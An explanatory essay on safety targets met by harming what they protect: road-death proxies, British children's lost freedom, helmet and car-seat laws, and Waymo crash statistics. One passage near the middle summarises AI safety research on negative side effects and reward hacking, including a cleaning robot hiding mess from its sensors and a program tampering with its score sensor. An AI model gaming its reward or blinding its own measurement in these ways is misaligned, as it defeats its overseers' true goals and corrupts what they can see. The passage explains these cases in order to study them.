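# Safety targets that are met by harming what they protect: the traffic example and how designers detect such side effects

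## How can a safety target be met by making people worse off?

A safety target requires a person, an agency or a machine to reduce some measurable harm, such as yearly road deaths. Often the number falls because the activity has become less dangerous. It can also fall because people do less of the activity, and they may lose more from giving up something useful than they gain in safety. If a computer program controlled every road in a country and its only instruction was to minimise road deaths, the surest way to do so would be to stop all travel. This would not be a programming error, because the instruction gives no weight to school runs, wages or hospital visits.

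The *proxy objective*, or *proxy*, is the measurable quantity that a person, agency or machine has been told to improve, here the death count. It stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the people who set the proxy want overall, including things they never wrote down. An *optimiser* is anything that searches for the actions that score best on an objective. It can be a program, a road agency or a manager whose bonus depends on a figure. A *side effect* is a change caused by pursuing the objective that the objective does not measure. Side effects can be welcome, since a street with a safer layout may also be quieter. When improving the proxy makes the true objective worse off, the result is *proxy failure*, a term that Yohan John and colleagues use in a general theory of such cases.

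In road safety research, *exposure* is how much of a risky activity takes place, such as the number of trips made or miles travelled. *The Concept of Exposure to the Risk of a Road Traffic Accident* (Wolfe, 1982) defines it more broadly as being in any situation with some risk of a road accident, which includes being asleep in a ground-floor bedroom, since cars sometimes crash into houses.

### Risk times exposure

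Take each kind of trip separately. Write r for the risk of death per trip and n for the number of trips of that kind. Then

deaths = r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + r₃n₃ + …

Traffic deaths equal the number of trips multiplied by the risk of death per trip. This is true whatever people do, because risk per trip is defined as deaths divided by trips. An optimiser that minimises deaths can therefore either make trips safer or reduce the number of trips, and the formula gives no reason to prefer safer trips.

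Nilsson (2004), in the Swedish engineering thesis *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, splits the risk term once more, so that fatalities equal exposure, times injuries per unit of exposure, times deaths per injury. Nilsson sorts common measures by the factor they change. Street lighting and speed enforcement lower the chance of a crash, while helmets, seat belts and side barriers make a crash less harmful. The thesis lists public transport, the regulation of vehicle traffic and "measures to change the number of trips" under exposure. *Traffic safety*, Connected Automated Driving's May 2025 guidance on evaluating automated vehicles, uses the same three factors.

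Some measures change every factor at once. In Nilsson's model, the number of fatal accidents varies with the fourth power of average speed, so a 10% drop in speed reduces them to about 66% of their previous number (0.9⁴). Nilsson also expects a lower speed limit to reduce traffic somewhat. A planner who sees only the fall in deaths cannot tell how much came from safer driving and how much from journeys that people gave up. Researchers could measure this, but Nilsson remarks that the effect of safety measures on exposure is "seldom investigated or presented".

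### An invented town

This example uses an invented town and round numbers. Each year the town's residents make 10 million trips on foot, on which 10 people die, and 90 million trips by car, on which another 10 die. Each trip is worth $12 to the person who makes it, after costs. The town values each death avoided at $10 million. Its council is considering three proposals.

The first is to redesign the roads, which costs $40 million and cuts the risk of every trip by 30%. Six fewer people die, a gain worth $60 million, so the town is $20 million better off. The second is to close roads until people make half as many trips of each kind. Deaths fall by 10, a gain worth $100 million, but residents lose 50 million trips worth $600 million. The third is to ban walking. That also prevents 10 deaths, but residents lose 10 million trips worth $120 million.

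| Proposal | Trips left (millions) | Deaths | Deaths per 10 million trips | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | $0 |
| Road redesign | 100 | 14 | 1.4 | +$20 million |
| Road closures | 50 | 10 | 2.0 | −$500 million |
| Walking ban | 90 | 10 | 1.11 | −$20 million |

A council that looks only at the death count will rank both restrictions, with 10 deaths each, above redesign, with 14. It will also have no way to choose between the two restrictions, although one costs the town twenty-five times as much as the other.

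The usual remedy is to divide deaths by exposure, here the number of trips. The closures then show no benefit, because deaths and trips both halved and the rate stays at 2.0. But the walking ban now ranks first, at 1.11, even though it makes nobody safer either. A driver faces the same risk as before, one death per nine million trips. The average improved because the ban removed the riskiest trips.

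The rate is also a flawed target because it can fall while deaths rise. Suppose the council leaves the walkers alone and persuades drivers to make another 90 million car trips at the usual risk. Deaths rise from 20 to 30, but the rate falls from 2.0 to about 1.6 because the extra trips are safer than the average. An optimiser minimising the rate would score this as an improvement.

Redesign ranks first only in the last column, because only that column includes the value of the lost trips.

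The Dutch road safety institute SWOV reports that, per kilometre travelled in 2012–2021, pedestrians had six times the risk of death of car occupants, and cyclists eight times. In the invented town, walking is nine times as deadly as driving per trip. That figure is high, because people walk much shorter distances than they drive, so a sixfold gap per kilometre would be smaller per trip and might vanish. In a separate report, SWOV concluded that no single measure of exposure suits every safety study, and that researchers must fit the definition to the question.

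### The prices are open to dispute

The full account needs prices for a trip and for a death avoided. People disagree about both prices, and some reject setting them at all.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists values for lives and travel time to use in judging new rules. The value for lives, which economists call the value of a statistical life, is $14.2 million for base year 2025 in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that, despite its name, the figure is a value for reductions in risk, not for life as such. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death among them, on average.

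Valuing each death at $14.2 million instead of the town's $10 million turns the walking ban's $20 million loss into a $22 million gain, so the choice of value decides whether the ban beats doing nothing. Redesign still ranks first because its gain also rises, to $45 million, and the ban overtakes it only above $20 million per death. The FAA gives a range of $7.9 million to $18.5 million for testing how much a result depends on this value. Redesign stays first throughout that range, though its lead is only $6 million at the top.

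The dollar value of a trip is the weaker assumption. At $10 million per death, the ban does more good than harm if a walk is worth less than $8. The example's $12 assumes that people lose the full value of a banned walk, but someone who can drive instead loses less and adds slightly to car deaths. A real council would have to find out what people would do instead of walking, and it could easily be wrong.

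The unit of value is also a choice. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, values a year of life where others value a life. His estimate, from the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), is $600,000 to $800,000 a year at a 3% interest rate, based on fatality rates by industry and occupation. Applying the midpoint at every age is a simplification, since Viscusi also studies how the value changes with age. On that basis, a victim with forty years left counts for about $16 million, and one with ten years left for about $6 million. The ban then looks much worse than before if the town's dead pedestrians are mostly old, and better if they are mostly children.

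*Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) sets out the Swedish approach to road safety, under which nobody should eventually die or suffer serious injury on the roads. One of its ethical rules is that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". An optimiser given only that rule would have no reason to stop short of emptying the roads. But *Vision Zero* was not written for an optimiser, and its other principles point towards redesigning the road system. They make the system's designers responsible for its safety, and require them to act when road users break the rules and someone gets hurt.

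A council that refuses to put a dollar value on preventing a death is still trading trips for lives. The walking ban eliminates one million walks for each death it prevents, and the closures eliminate five million trips. If the council accepts the ban but rejects the closures, it has set a limit on how many trips it will give up to prevent a death.

The refusal does protect things that are hard to value in money. A walking ban falls hardest on people who have no car, and the $12 average hides this. In its guidance on the value of a statistical life, the US Department of Homeland Security (2024) tells analysts to consider equity, human dignity and fairness even where they cannot quantify them. Training slides from the US Department of Transportation (2026) list unquantified benefits as the last step of a cost-benefit analysis.

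An analysis can leave out lives as easily as it can leave out trips. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would end its long-standing practice of calculating the economic benefits to health when it sets air pollution limits. An analysis that lists the cost of cleaner air in dollars but assigns no dollar value to the illness it prevents is incomplete in the opposite way from the town's death count, which leaves out trips.

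### Three routes to a better number

A death count can fall because an activity became less dangerous, because people did less of it, or because some of the harm moved somewhere nobody counts it.

People who set a safety target usually want travel to become less dangerous. Wolfe retells an example from the Ohio Turnpike, a toll road whose operators knew both the accidents and the traffic on every tenth of a mile. The road as a whole had 96 accidents per 100 million miles travelled, but sections that combined a slight curve with a 3% downhill slope had 665. Many of those accidents happened in the wet, and the researchers traced them to a road surface with too little sideways tilt to drain properly. They recommended new design standards for such sections, which did not require anyone to travel less.

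**Less activity** is how the closures and the walking ban meet the target. This isn't always bad, since a new bus line that lets people leave the car at home also cuts exposure, and the passengers may be glad of it. But people are worse off when they lose trips they wanted. One possible explanation for the long fall in British child road deaths is that parents took their children off the streets.

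Cutting traffic can also fail to reduce deaths. The invented-town example holds the risk of each remaining trip fixed, but in real traffic that risk can change. According to early figures in *2020 fatality data show increased traffic fatalities during pandemic*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Americans drove about 13.2% fewer miles in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, but traffic deaths rose by an estimated 7.2%. NHTSA's final data show that police-reported crashes fell by 22% and injuries by 17%, but 38,824 people died, the most since 2007. The death rate per mile rose by 21%. McCahill (2021), in *Traffic congestion vanished and more people died on the roads*, blamed the increase on empty roads, which encouraged speeding and careless driving.

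ACEP Now (2021), a magazine for emergency physicians, compared road deaths during parts of that year with the same months of 2019. Deaths were 10.2% lower in April and May, when the most people stayed at home, but 14.2% higher in June and July, as the country reopened. Seat belt use had also dropped, from 78.1% of drivers to 71.6%. Because a pandemic changes far more than traffic, these figures don't isolate the effect of a road closure. They show that the two factors in the identity can move in opposite directions, and that the rise in risk can be the larger change.

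A safety target can be met by **moving harm outside the count**, which leaves both danger and activity roughly unchanged. Wolfe pointed out that police accident files usually hold only crashes that involve a motor vehicle, so collisions between two cyclists, or between a cyclist and a pedestrian, tend to go unrecorded. If a city persuades drivers to cycle, some of their future injuries will therefore be missing from the files. The change may still benefit them, but the files will overstate the benefit. Similarly, a town that counts only deaths within its own boundary can improve its figure by sending lorries through the next village.

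People who set targets can have good reasons to change what the targets count. *This is Vision Zero*, from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), describes a change of proxy from preventing accidents to preventing deaths and serious injuries. Most people would agree with the new measure, under which a junction succeeds if it replaces a few fatal crashes with a larger number of dented bumpers, even though it fails by the old one.

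Falsifying records is a separate problem. An official who leaves a death out of the register makes the figure false, and an audit can catch this. On each of the three routes the figure is true, so an auditor who rechecked every death within the definition would reach the same total. Under the walking ban, for example, exactly 10 people did die, so an audit would find no error. Accurate records therefore don't protect against proxy failure.

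### Where the ideas come from

Two laws about this problem, both from the 1970s, are named after social scientists. One is Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes and had been putting forward versions of the idea since 1969. It says that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. The process can be distorted even when the statistic remains accurate. Campbell gave the example of Soviet nail factories, where managers with a quota by weight made the largest nails and managers with a quota by number made the smallest. They could meet either quota honestly and still leave customers without the nails they needed.

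In 1975, at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed the new policy of steering an economy by targets for the money supply. He observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he later called this a throwaway remark. The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 was writing about British universities.

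Goodhart's law fits the town only loosely. It describes a correlation, such as the one between money supply and inflation, that breaks down when policymakers try to exploit it. The town's death count still measures deaths accurately, but it never measured the value of a trip, even before it became a target. That omission did little harm while councils only repaired roads.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a closer description. It discusses systems that learn by trial and error from a *reward function*, the formula that scores them. In one example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward function covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper calls this a negative side effect. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so even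 a tiny gain on the task can justify a great deal of damage elsewhere. The walking ban has the same structure, with 10 million walks in place of the vase.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished this from *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an easy way to a high score that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers now often use that term more broadly, for any trained system that scores well on its reward function but does poorly on the true objective. The paper's examples of an office cleaning robot match several of the cases above. If the robot earns its reward by using cleaning supplies, because a clean office normally goes with high bleach consumption, it may pour the bleach down the drain, which is an example of Goodhart's broken correlation. If it earns its reward by seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, leaving the mess in place but uncounted. The paper also describes a game-playing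 program that tampers with the sensor that keeps its score, as in the case of the official with the register.

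## Why did British child road deaths fall as traffic grew?

*One False Move* (Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg, 1990) reports that traffic in Britain nearly doubled between 1971 and 1990, while the number of children who died on the roads nearly halved. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023, first published in 1992) reports that yearly child road deaths were half their 1923 level, despite more than 25 times as much traffic.

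Britain's Department of Transport claimed the fall in child casualties as a success for its road safety policy. Mayer Hillman, a researcher at the Policy Studies Institute in London, suspected that parents had stopped letting their children out alone. If so, casualties fell because children gave up walking and playing near traffic, not because the roads had become less dangerous. Nobody had ordered parents to restrict their children, and they had no target to meet.

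### The same schools, nineteen years apart

In 1971 Hillman's team surveyed 629 children aged 7 to 11 at primary schools in inner London, the new town of Stevenage, the edge of Nottingham, the market town of Winchester and rural Oxfordshire. The children filled in questionnaires in class about how they travelled and whether an adult went with them. In 1990 Hillman returned to the same schools with two geographers, John Adams and John Whitelegg, and put nearly identical questions to 541 children of the same ages. They added secondary schools, a questionnaire for parents, and ten schools in West Germany.

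In 1971, 80% of the seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult, compared with 9% in 1990. Adams recalls in *The demise of the free-range child* that the change was "even more dramatic than we had anticipated".

Shaw, Watson and colleagues repeated the survey in 2010 and reported the results in *Children's independent mobility* (2013). They used nearby replacements for three English schools that could not take part. All three rounds of the survey asked about "licences", the things parents let a child do without an adult.

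| Primary school children in England who could, alone: | 1971 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel home from school | 86% | 35% | 25% |
| Cross main roads (children's answers) | 72% | 51% | 55% |
| Use local buses (children's answers) | 48% | 15% | 12% |

These figures are not national estimates, because the researchers chose the areas for variety and head teachers picked the classes. The original 1971 data no longer exist, so nobody can reanalyse them. In 1990, 51% of the children said they could cross main roads alone, but only 22% of the parents agreed. Accounts also differ on what the headline 80% figure measures. Some describe it as the share of children who went to school alone, and others as the share whose parents allowed it.

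Still, it is hard to see how any of this could turn a small change into a drop from 80% to 9%, and other evidence also shows a large drop. National travel figures show that 21% of British children aged 5 to 10 travelled to school alone in 1985/86, and 9% in 2004. When Colin Pooley and colleagues interviewed people in Manchester and Lancaster, about 40% of those born between 1932 and 1941 had gone to school alone at the age of 10 or 11, compared with about 9% of those born in 1990–91.

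English parents mostly gave traffic as their reason. But the amount of traffic cannot be the whole explanation, because West German families owned more cars, yet 91% of the German primary school children came home from school alone in 1990.

### Roberts's argument

The surveys showed that children had lost freedom, but not that this was why fewer of them died. Ian Roberts, an injury researcher at the University of Auckland, argued that it was the reason in *Why have child pedestrian death rates fallen?* (BMJ, 1993), mostly by ruling out other explanations. Between 1968 and 1987, pedestrian deaths per head of population in England and Wales fell by 67% among children under five and by 39% among those aged 5 to 14.

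He first rejected training as the explanation. Britain had put most of its effort into teaching children to cross roads, through programmes such as the Green Cross Code. Some North American studies reported large reductions in injuries from similar lessons, but they only compared injuries before and after, and injuries may have been falling anyway. More rigorous studies found small gains. The lessons also went mainly to schoolchildren, but deaths fell most among children too young for school.

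After his paper appeared, an article from Radical Statistics, a British group of statisticians, complained that people still took falling casualty numbers as evidence that road safety education worked. The government's own briefing paper had suggested that a lack of traffic calming might explain Britain's relatively poor record on child pedestrian safety.

Another possible explanation is better medical care, which would save children after a collision and so make deaths fall faster than injuries. Between 1968 and 1987, child pedestrian casualties in British police records fell by 49% and deaths by 61%, so most of the decline in deaths came from fewer collisions. Deaths per casualty fell by only about a quarter (0.39 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.76), and Roberts distrusted even that figure because police records miss many injured children, and because the under-fives, who are more likely to die when a car hits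 them, may have become a smaller share of the casualties.

Roberts's remaining explanation was that children were less exposed to traffic, and the age pattern supported it. Parents can keep a three-year-old away from traffic more easily than a twelve-year-old, so if children were spending less time near traffic, the youngest should have benefited most, as they apparently did. In Manchester the pedestrian injury rate among children aged 11 to 14 rose by 15% between 1969 and 1987. Roberts also cited a North American study that compared injured children with uninjured ones. Children with no play area next to their home had about five times the odds of a pedestrian injury, probably because they played in the street instead.

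Roberts also drew on figures from New Zealand, where the government restricted car use after the 1970s energy crisis and traffic stopped growing for seven years. Child pedestrian deaths per head, which had been rising in step with traffic, fell by 46% in that period. If traffic were all that mattered, they should have levelled off. Roberts inferred that something else had already been reducing deaths, and that growing traffic had hidden its effect. In Britain, where deaths fell even while traffic grew, that other influence must have been stronger.

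The New Zealand figures are good evidence of a second influence but don't show what it was. The country also cut its open-road speed limit to save fuel, which would have prevented some deaths by itself, though probably not many in the towns where most children walk.

A larger gap in the elimination is that Roberts ruled out lessons and hospitals but did not examine changes to streets and vehicles. Better crossings or brakes would also have reduced collisions. The age pattern suggests why deaths fell more among under-fives than among older children, but the 39% fall that both groups share could have come from anything that protects pedestrians of every age. The surveys showing lost freedom also begin at age seven, so they provide no direct evidence about under-fives, whose deaths fell most.

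### How much of the fall came from lost freedom?

Four years later, Carolyn DiGuiseppi, Roberts and Leah Li tested the idea in *Influence of changing travel patterns on child death rates from injury* (1997) by comparing child deaths in England and Wales with national surveys of how far children travelled. Between 1985 and 1992, pedestrian deaths fell by 37% per child but by only 24% per mile walked. If children had kept walking as far as before, at the lower risk per mile, deaths would have fallen by 24%. So the decline in walking explains a little over a third of the fall, and the lower risk per mile explains the rest.

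This is better evidence than the school surveys, but it covers only the end of the period Roberts studied. It may also understate his case, because a mile a child walks holding a parent's hand counts the same as a mile walked alone. Some of the drop in risk per mile could therefore come from lost independence.

His explanation fits the years after 1990 less well. Roberts gives an average of 239 child pedestrian deaths a year in England and Wales during the 1980s. According to *Public health need and practice* by NICE, which issues health guidance in England, 65 children under 15 died on the roads of Great Britain in 2009, including cyclists and car passengers. Child pedestrian deaths must therefore have fallen by more than 70%. Children's freedom changed far less over those years. The share of primary school children who came home alone fell from 35% to 25%, and the share who could cross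 main roads hardly changed. Most of the licences for secondary school children stayed about the same.

Children's exposure to traffic did keep falling in other ways. NICE reports that children walked 19% fewer miles in 2003 than in 1985 and cycled 58% fewer. In a 2007 survey, 71% of adults remembered playing outside near home every day as children, while 21% of children said they did so. Adults may overstate how often they played outside, and even a large drop in street play seems unlikely to explain a 70% fall in deaths by itself.

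Slower traffic may explain part of the fall. According to NICE, pedestrians have a 90% chance of surviving a collision below 30 kilometres per hour, but less than a 50% chance at 45. *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* (Grundy et al., 2009) found that road casualties fell by about 42% where London introduced 20 mph zones, after allowing for the general downward trend, and that the youngest children benefited most. The study did not record how many children were out walking. Britain only began to build these zones in the 1990s, so they can't explain the earlier decline. *A review of injury epidemiology in the UK and Europe* also lists better trauma care and traffic safety programmes as causes of falling child deaths, along with the decline in walking and cycling.

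*A decade of child pedestrian safety in England* reports that child pedestrian crashes continued to fall, dropping by more than half since 2011, although its data end in 2020, when the pandemic kept many children at home. Primary school children were still walking to school. They made 46% of their school journeys on foot in 2019, the lowest share on record, and 51% in 2024, according to *Numbers walking to school rising from pre-Covid ‘all-time low’* (Huseyin, 2025).

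The evidence supports a more modest claim than Roberts made. Before 1990, children's retreat from the streets probably saved many, and perhaps most, of the lives that the Department of Transport credited to its policy. It can't account for most of the fall in deaths since then.

It is hard to tell from a country's road death rate whether its roads have become safer or its children have been kept away from them. *Children's Independent Mobility* (Shaw, Bicket and colleagues, 2015) combined surveys of 18,303 children in 16 countries, conducted from 2010 to 2012. Finnish children had the most freedom, and most of them could cross main roads and go home from school alone by the age of eight. England ranked seventh. Finland's road death rate was close to those of Israel, which ranked ninth for children's freedom, and Ireland, which ranked twelfth. High danger and low freedom clearly went together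 only in the four countries with more than 10 road deaths per 100,000 people.

### Deaths per child or deaths per mile

Roberts also argued that hardly anyone had noticed the harm because officials measured the safety of driving and walking differently.

For people in cars, the established measure was deaths per vehicle mile. He quotes an American conference on injury control, which justified this measure by saying that roads exist to make travel possible and "mobility is of value". An official judged by that rate gets no credit for halving traffic, just as the council in the invented town did not improve its deaths per trip by closing its roads. For children on foot, the usual measure was injuries or deaths per head of population. That rate doesn't account for how much children walk, so it improves when they stay indoors, even if nobody has decided that their walking is worthless.

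Roberts uses hospital figures from New Zealand to show how badly this can mislead. Each year, 65.9 per 100,000 three-year-olds went to hospital as injured pedestrians, compared with 68.9 per 100,000 six-year-olds. The younger children's rate was probably lower because they spend less time near traffic. Treating the rates as a measure of safety would imply that three-year-olds cope with traffic slightly better than six-year-olds.

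DiGuiseppi, Roberts and Li's results for 1985–1992 show what a change of denominator does. The last column follows from the other two.

| Children travelling | Deaths per child | Deaths per mile | Miles per child (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | −37% | −24% | −17% |
| By bicycle | −38% | −20% | −22% |
| By car | −21% | −42% | +36% |

Deaths per child fell more for walking and cycling than for car travel, but deaths per mile travelled fell about twice as much for car travel as for either of the others. A minister praising the country's work for child pedestrians would therefore cite the per-child figures, while a critic would cite the per-mile figures.

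Risk can also be measured by time spent travelling. Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, complain that official British reports did not allow a fair comparison between ways of travelling. They calculated deaths per hour of travel in England and found that the rates for walking, cycling and driving were within a factor of about three of each other. The gaps in SWOV's Dutch figures are much wider, probably in large part because those figures are per kilometre, and people cover far more ground in an hour by car than on foot.

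None of these rates would have shown the change Hillman found, because a child walking to school with a parent covers the same distance in the same time as a child walking alone. Hillman and his colleagues therefore proposed measuring children's independence directly and treating it as a sign of how dangerous parents think the roads are.

### What the children lost

If child deaths fell because children lost freedom, that is a proxy failure only if the lost freedom was worth more than the lives saved, and no one has shown that with any precision. Roberts listed the likely harms as less exercise, family tensions that might turn violent when children were confined to the home, and a heavier burden on poorer families. A third of British households had no car, and poor children, who already faced about three times the risk of pedestrian injury, had fewer places to play other than the street.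 Parents also spent hours escorting their children.

Some of this was not a loss, since parents in the 2010 survey said they collected their children partly for the company, the exercise or the chance to meet other people. University of Exeter's *Kids face a cliff edge in independence which can impact mental health*, on research from 2026 with almost 9,000 children and young people in England, reports that greater independence did not automatically go with better wellbeing. Among adolescents who felt unsafe travelling in their neighbourhood, those with more independence had lower wellbeing. This is a correlation, but it suggests that sending children back onto unchanged roads would not undo the harm. The 2015 report by Shaw and colleagues likewise recommends removing danger from the roads rather than keeping children away from it.

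The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy*, from January 2026, aims to cut the number of under-16s killed or seriously injured in Great Britain by 70% by 2035, from a 2022–2024 baseline. Like earlier targets, it counts casualties, so a child who stays indoors helps to meet it as much as a child who crosses in front of slower cars. The planned measures are more reassuring than the target because they focus on speeding, drink and drug driving, and other dangers that drivers create (Department for Transport, 2026).

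One remedy is a *companion measure*, a second quantity that officials track alongside the proxy because it would reveal a harmful way of meeting the proxy. *Government failing to meet walk to school target*, from the British walking charity Living Streets, reports that the government is missing its existing target for walking to school. But walking is an imperfect companion measure because it doesn't show whether children travel with an adult. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of primary school children who walked to school stayed at a little over 60%, while the share who went with an adult rose from 64% to 77%.

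Playing Out (2026), a campaign for street play, wants planners to judge transport by how child-friendly it is. That is closer to what parents care about, but much harder to count. Safer roads alone would not persuade everyone to walk to school more. In the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025 travel to and from school*, safer roads were the most popular encouragement to do so, at 23%, but 58% of answers were that nothing would help. The main obstacle was distance.

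### Compulsory cycle helmets

British parents kept children off the streets without any law, but in Australia a safety law may have had a similar effect on cycling. In July 1990 the state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make all cyclists wear helmets. Max Cameron and colleagues, in *Mandatory bicycle helmet use following a decade of helmet promotion in Victoria, Australia* (1994), found that within a year helmet wearing rose from 31% to 75% and the number of cyclists killed or admitted to hospital with head injuries fell by 48%. But surveys in Melbourne found that children cycled 36% less, although adults seem to have cycled more.

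The injury figures give a rough way to separate the effect of helmets from the effect of less cycling. Head injuries fell by 48%, while hospital cases without a head injury, which a helmet can't prevent, fell by 23%. If the latter track the amount of cycling and the general danger of the roads, then head injuries fell by about a third beyond what either would explain (0.52 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.68). That third is a real benefit, but roughly half of the 48% fall has other causes. Not all of the 23% represents lost cycling, because Victoria also cracked down on speeding and drink-driving at about this time.

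Dorothy Robinson, an Australian statistician, drew a harsher conclusion in *Head injuries and bicycle helmet laws* (1996). In the Melbourne counts, 30 more teenagers wore helmets after the law, and 623 fewer were cycling. On those numbers, the law discouraged far more teenagers from cycling than it protected. Jake Olivier and colleagues replied in *No strong evidence bicycle helmet legislation deters cycling* (2016) that such counts are a poor guide to how much people cycle, and that better data show no clear lasting decline. The two sides agree more about helmets themselves. A 2016 review by Olivier and Prudence Creighton found that cyclists who wore helmets when they crashed had about half the odds of a head injury compared with those who didn't.

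The dispute over numbers matters because cycling is good exercise, and even a small decline could outweigh the injuries prevented. In the early 1990s Hillman estimated that cycling adds about twenty years of life for every year lost to accidents. Suppose, generously, that helmets halve the loss from accidents. Then for every year accidents would have taken, each person who keeps cycling gains half a year, and each person who gives up loses nineteen. On these figures, the law does net harm if more than one cyclist in 39 stops.

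The result depends heavily on the ratio, though. If the teenagers who gave up cycling took up football, their loss was much smaller than nineteen. Piet de Jong worked through a fuller version of this calculation in *The Health Impact of Mandatory Bicycle Helmet Laws* (2012) and concluded that a helmet law is likely to harm health overall where cycling is already safe, and might bring a small benefit where it is dangerous.

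Opponents of helmet laws sometimes also argue that helmets lead to *risk compensation*, the tendency of people who feel safer to take more risks. NICE gives the example of drivers who go faster when they have anti-lock brakes. In a 2019 review, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little evidence that cycle helmets have this effect.

### Child seats and third children

Since 1977, American states have steadily raised the age at which a child can stop riding in a safety seat. Many ordinary cars can't fit three safety seats across the back, so a couple with two young children may need a bigger car if they have a third. In *Car Seats as Contraception*, first circulated in 2020, finance researchers Jordan Nickerson and David Solomon tested whether this deters couples from having a third child.

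States raised the age for mandatory car seats at different times, so researchers could compare women whose two children both needed seats by law with similar women whose children did not both need them. Women in the first group were 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. The researchers estimate that in 2017 the laws prevented 57 child deaths in car crashes and about 8,000 births, or roughly 140 births for each death. They estimate that the laws have prevented 145,000 births since 1980.

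The obvious objection is that states with strict car seat laws might differ in other ways that affect family size. Nickerson and Solomon's best reply is that the effect appears only for third children, mostly in households with a car, and is larger when a man lives in the household, since both front seats are then likely to be taken. Any other cause would have to produce the same pattern. The total of 145,000 is less certain, because it adds up small yearly effects across four decades and because some of those couples may have had a third child later.

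Researchers also dispute how many lives the seats save. Michael Elliott and colleagues found in 2006 that seats cut the risk of death by 28% compared with ordinary seat belts, if parents did not seriously misuse them. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, found in 2008 that safety seats prevented no more deaths than seat belts among children aged two to six. Seats can also prevent nonfatal injuries.

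The hardest disagreement is about how to value a prevented birth. Some philosophers think that a child who never exists has lost nothing, so it is a mistake to weigh 8,000 births against 57 deaths. Others count a happy life that never begins as a great loss, and to them the laws look terrible. On either view, a couple who wanted a third child but did not have one because their back seat was too narrow have suffered a loss that crash statistics do not include.

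## What do crash counts miss about driverless cars?

Crash figures can also leave out harm caused by driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they sometimes stop in the road and stay there. If a stopped car blocks an ambulance without touching it, the crash rate doesn't include that harm.

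### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo cars had about 3 of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category until it obtains the police report.

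| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the count of injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of them are not reported to the police. It also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes per mile.

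In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, left the human figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the driverless ones. They read descriptions of 736 crashes that Waymo and its competitors had reported to the federal government, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

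The choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo's adjusted figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' unadjusted figure, for a wider area and earlier years, is 1.27. Adding unreported crashes would raise the unadjusted figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards crowded streets. Even so, Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate by the company's method and 76% below by the institute's.

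The average for human drivers is also a fairly low standard. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person could.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than safer driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's driverless sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of crash reports from every American operator, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Having nobody in the car does prevent injuries, but a human driver can't match that benefit by driving better.

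The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. Waymo excludes them because police records do not list untouched vehicles either, so counting them would hold its cars to a stricter standard. But if a driverless car stops abruptly and two other drivers collide while swerving around it, the comparison does not include that car.

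Crash reports reveal little about how often driverless cars stop in awkward places. In collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. These figures don't distinguish cars that braked in time from cars that had stopped where no human driver would. In rear-end crashes, human-driven cars were stationary at least as often as driverless ones.

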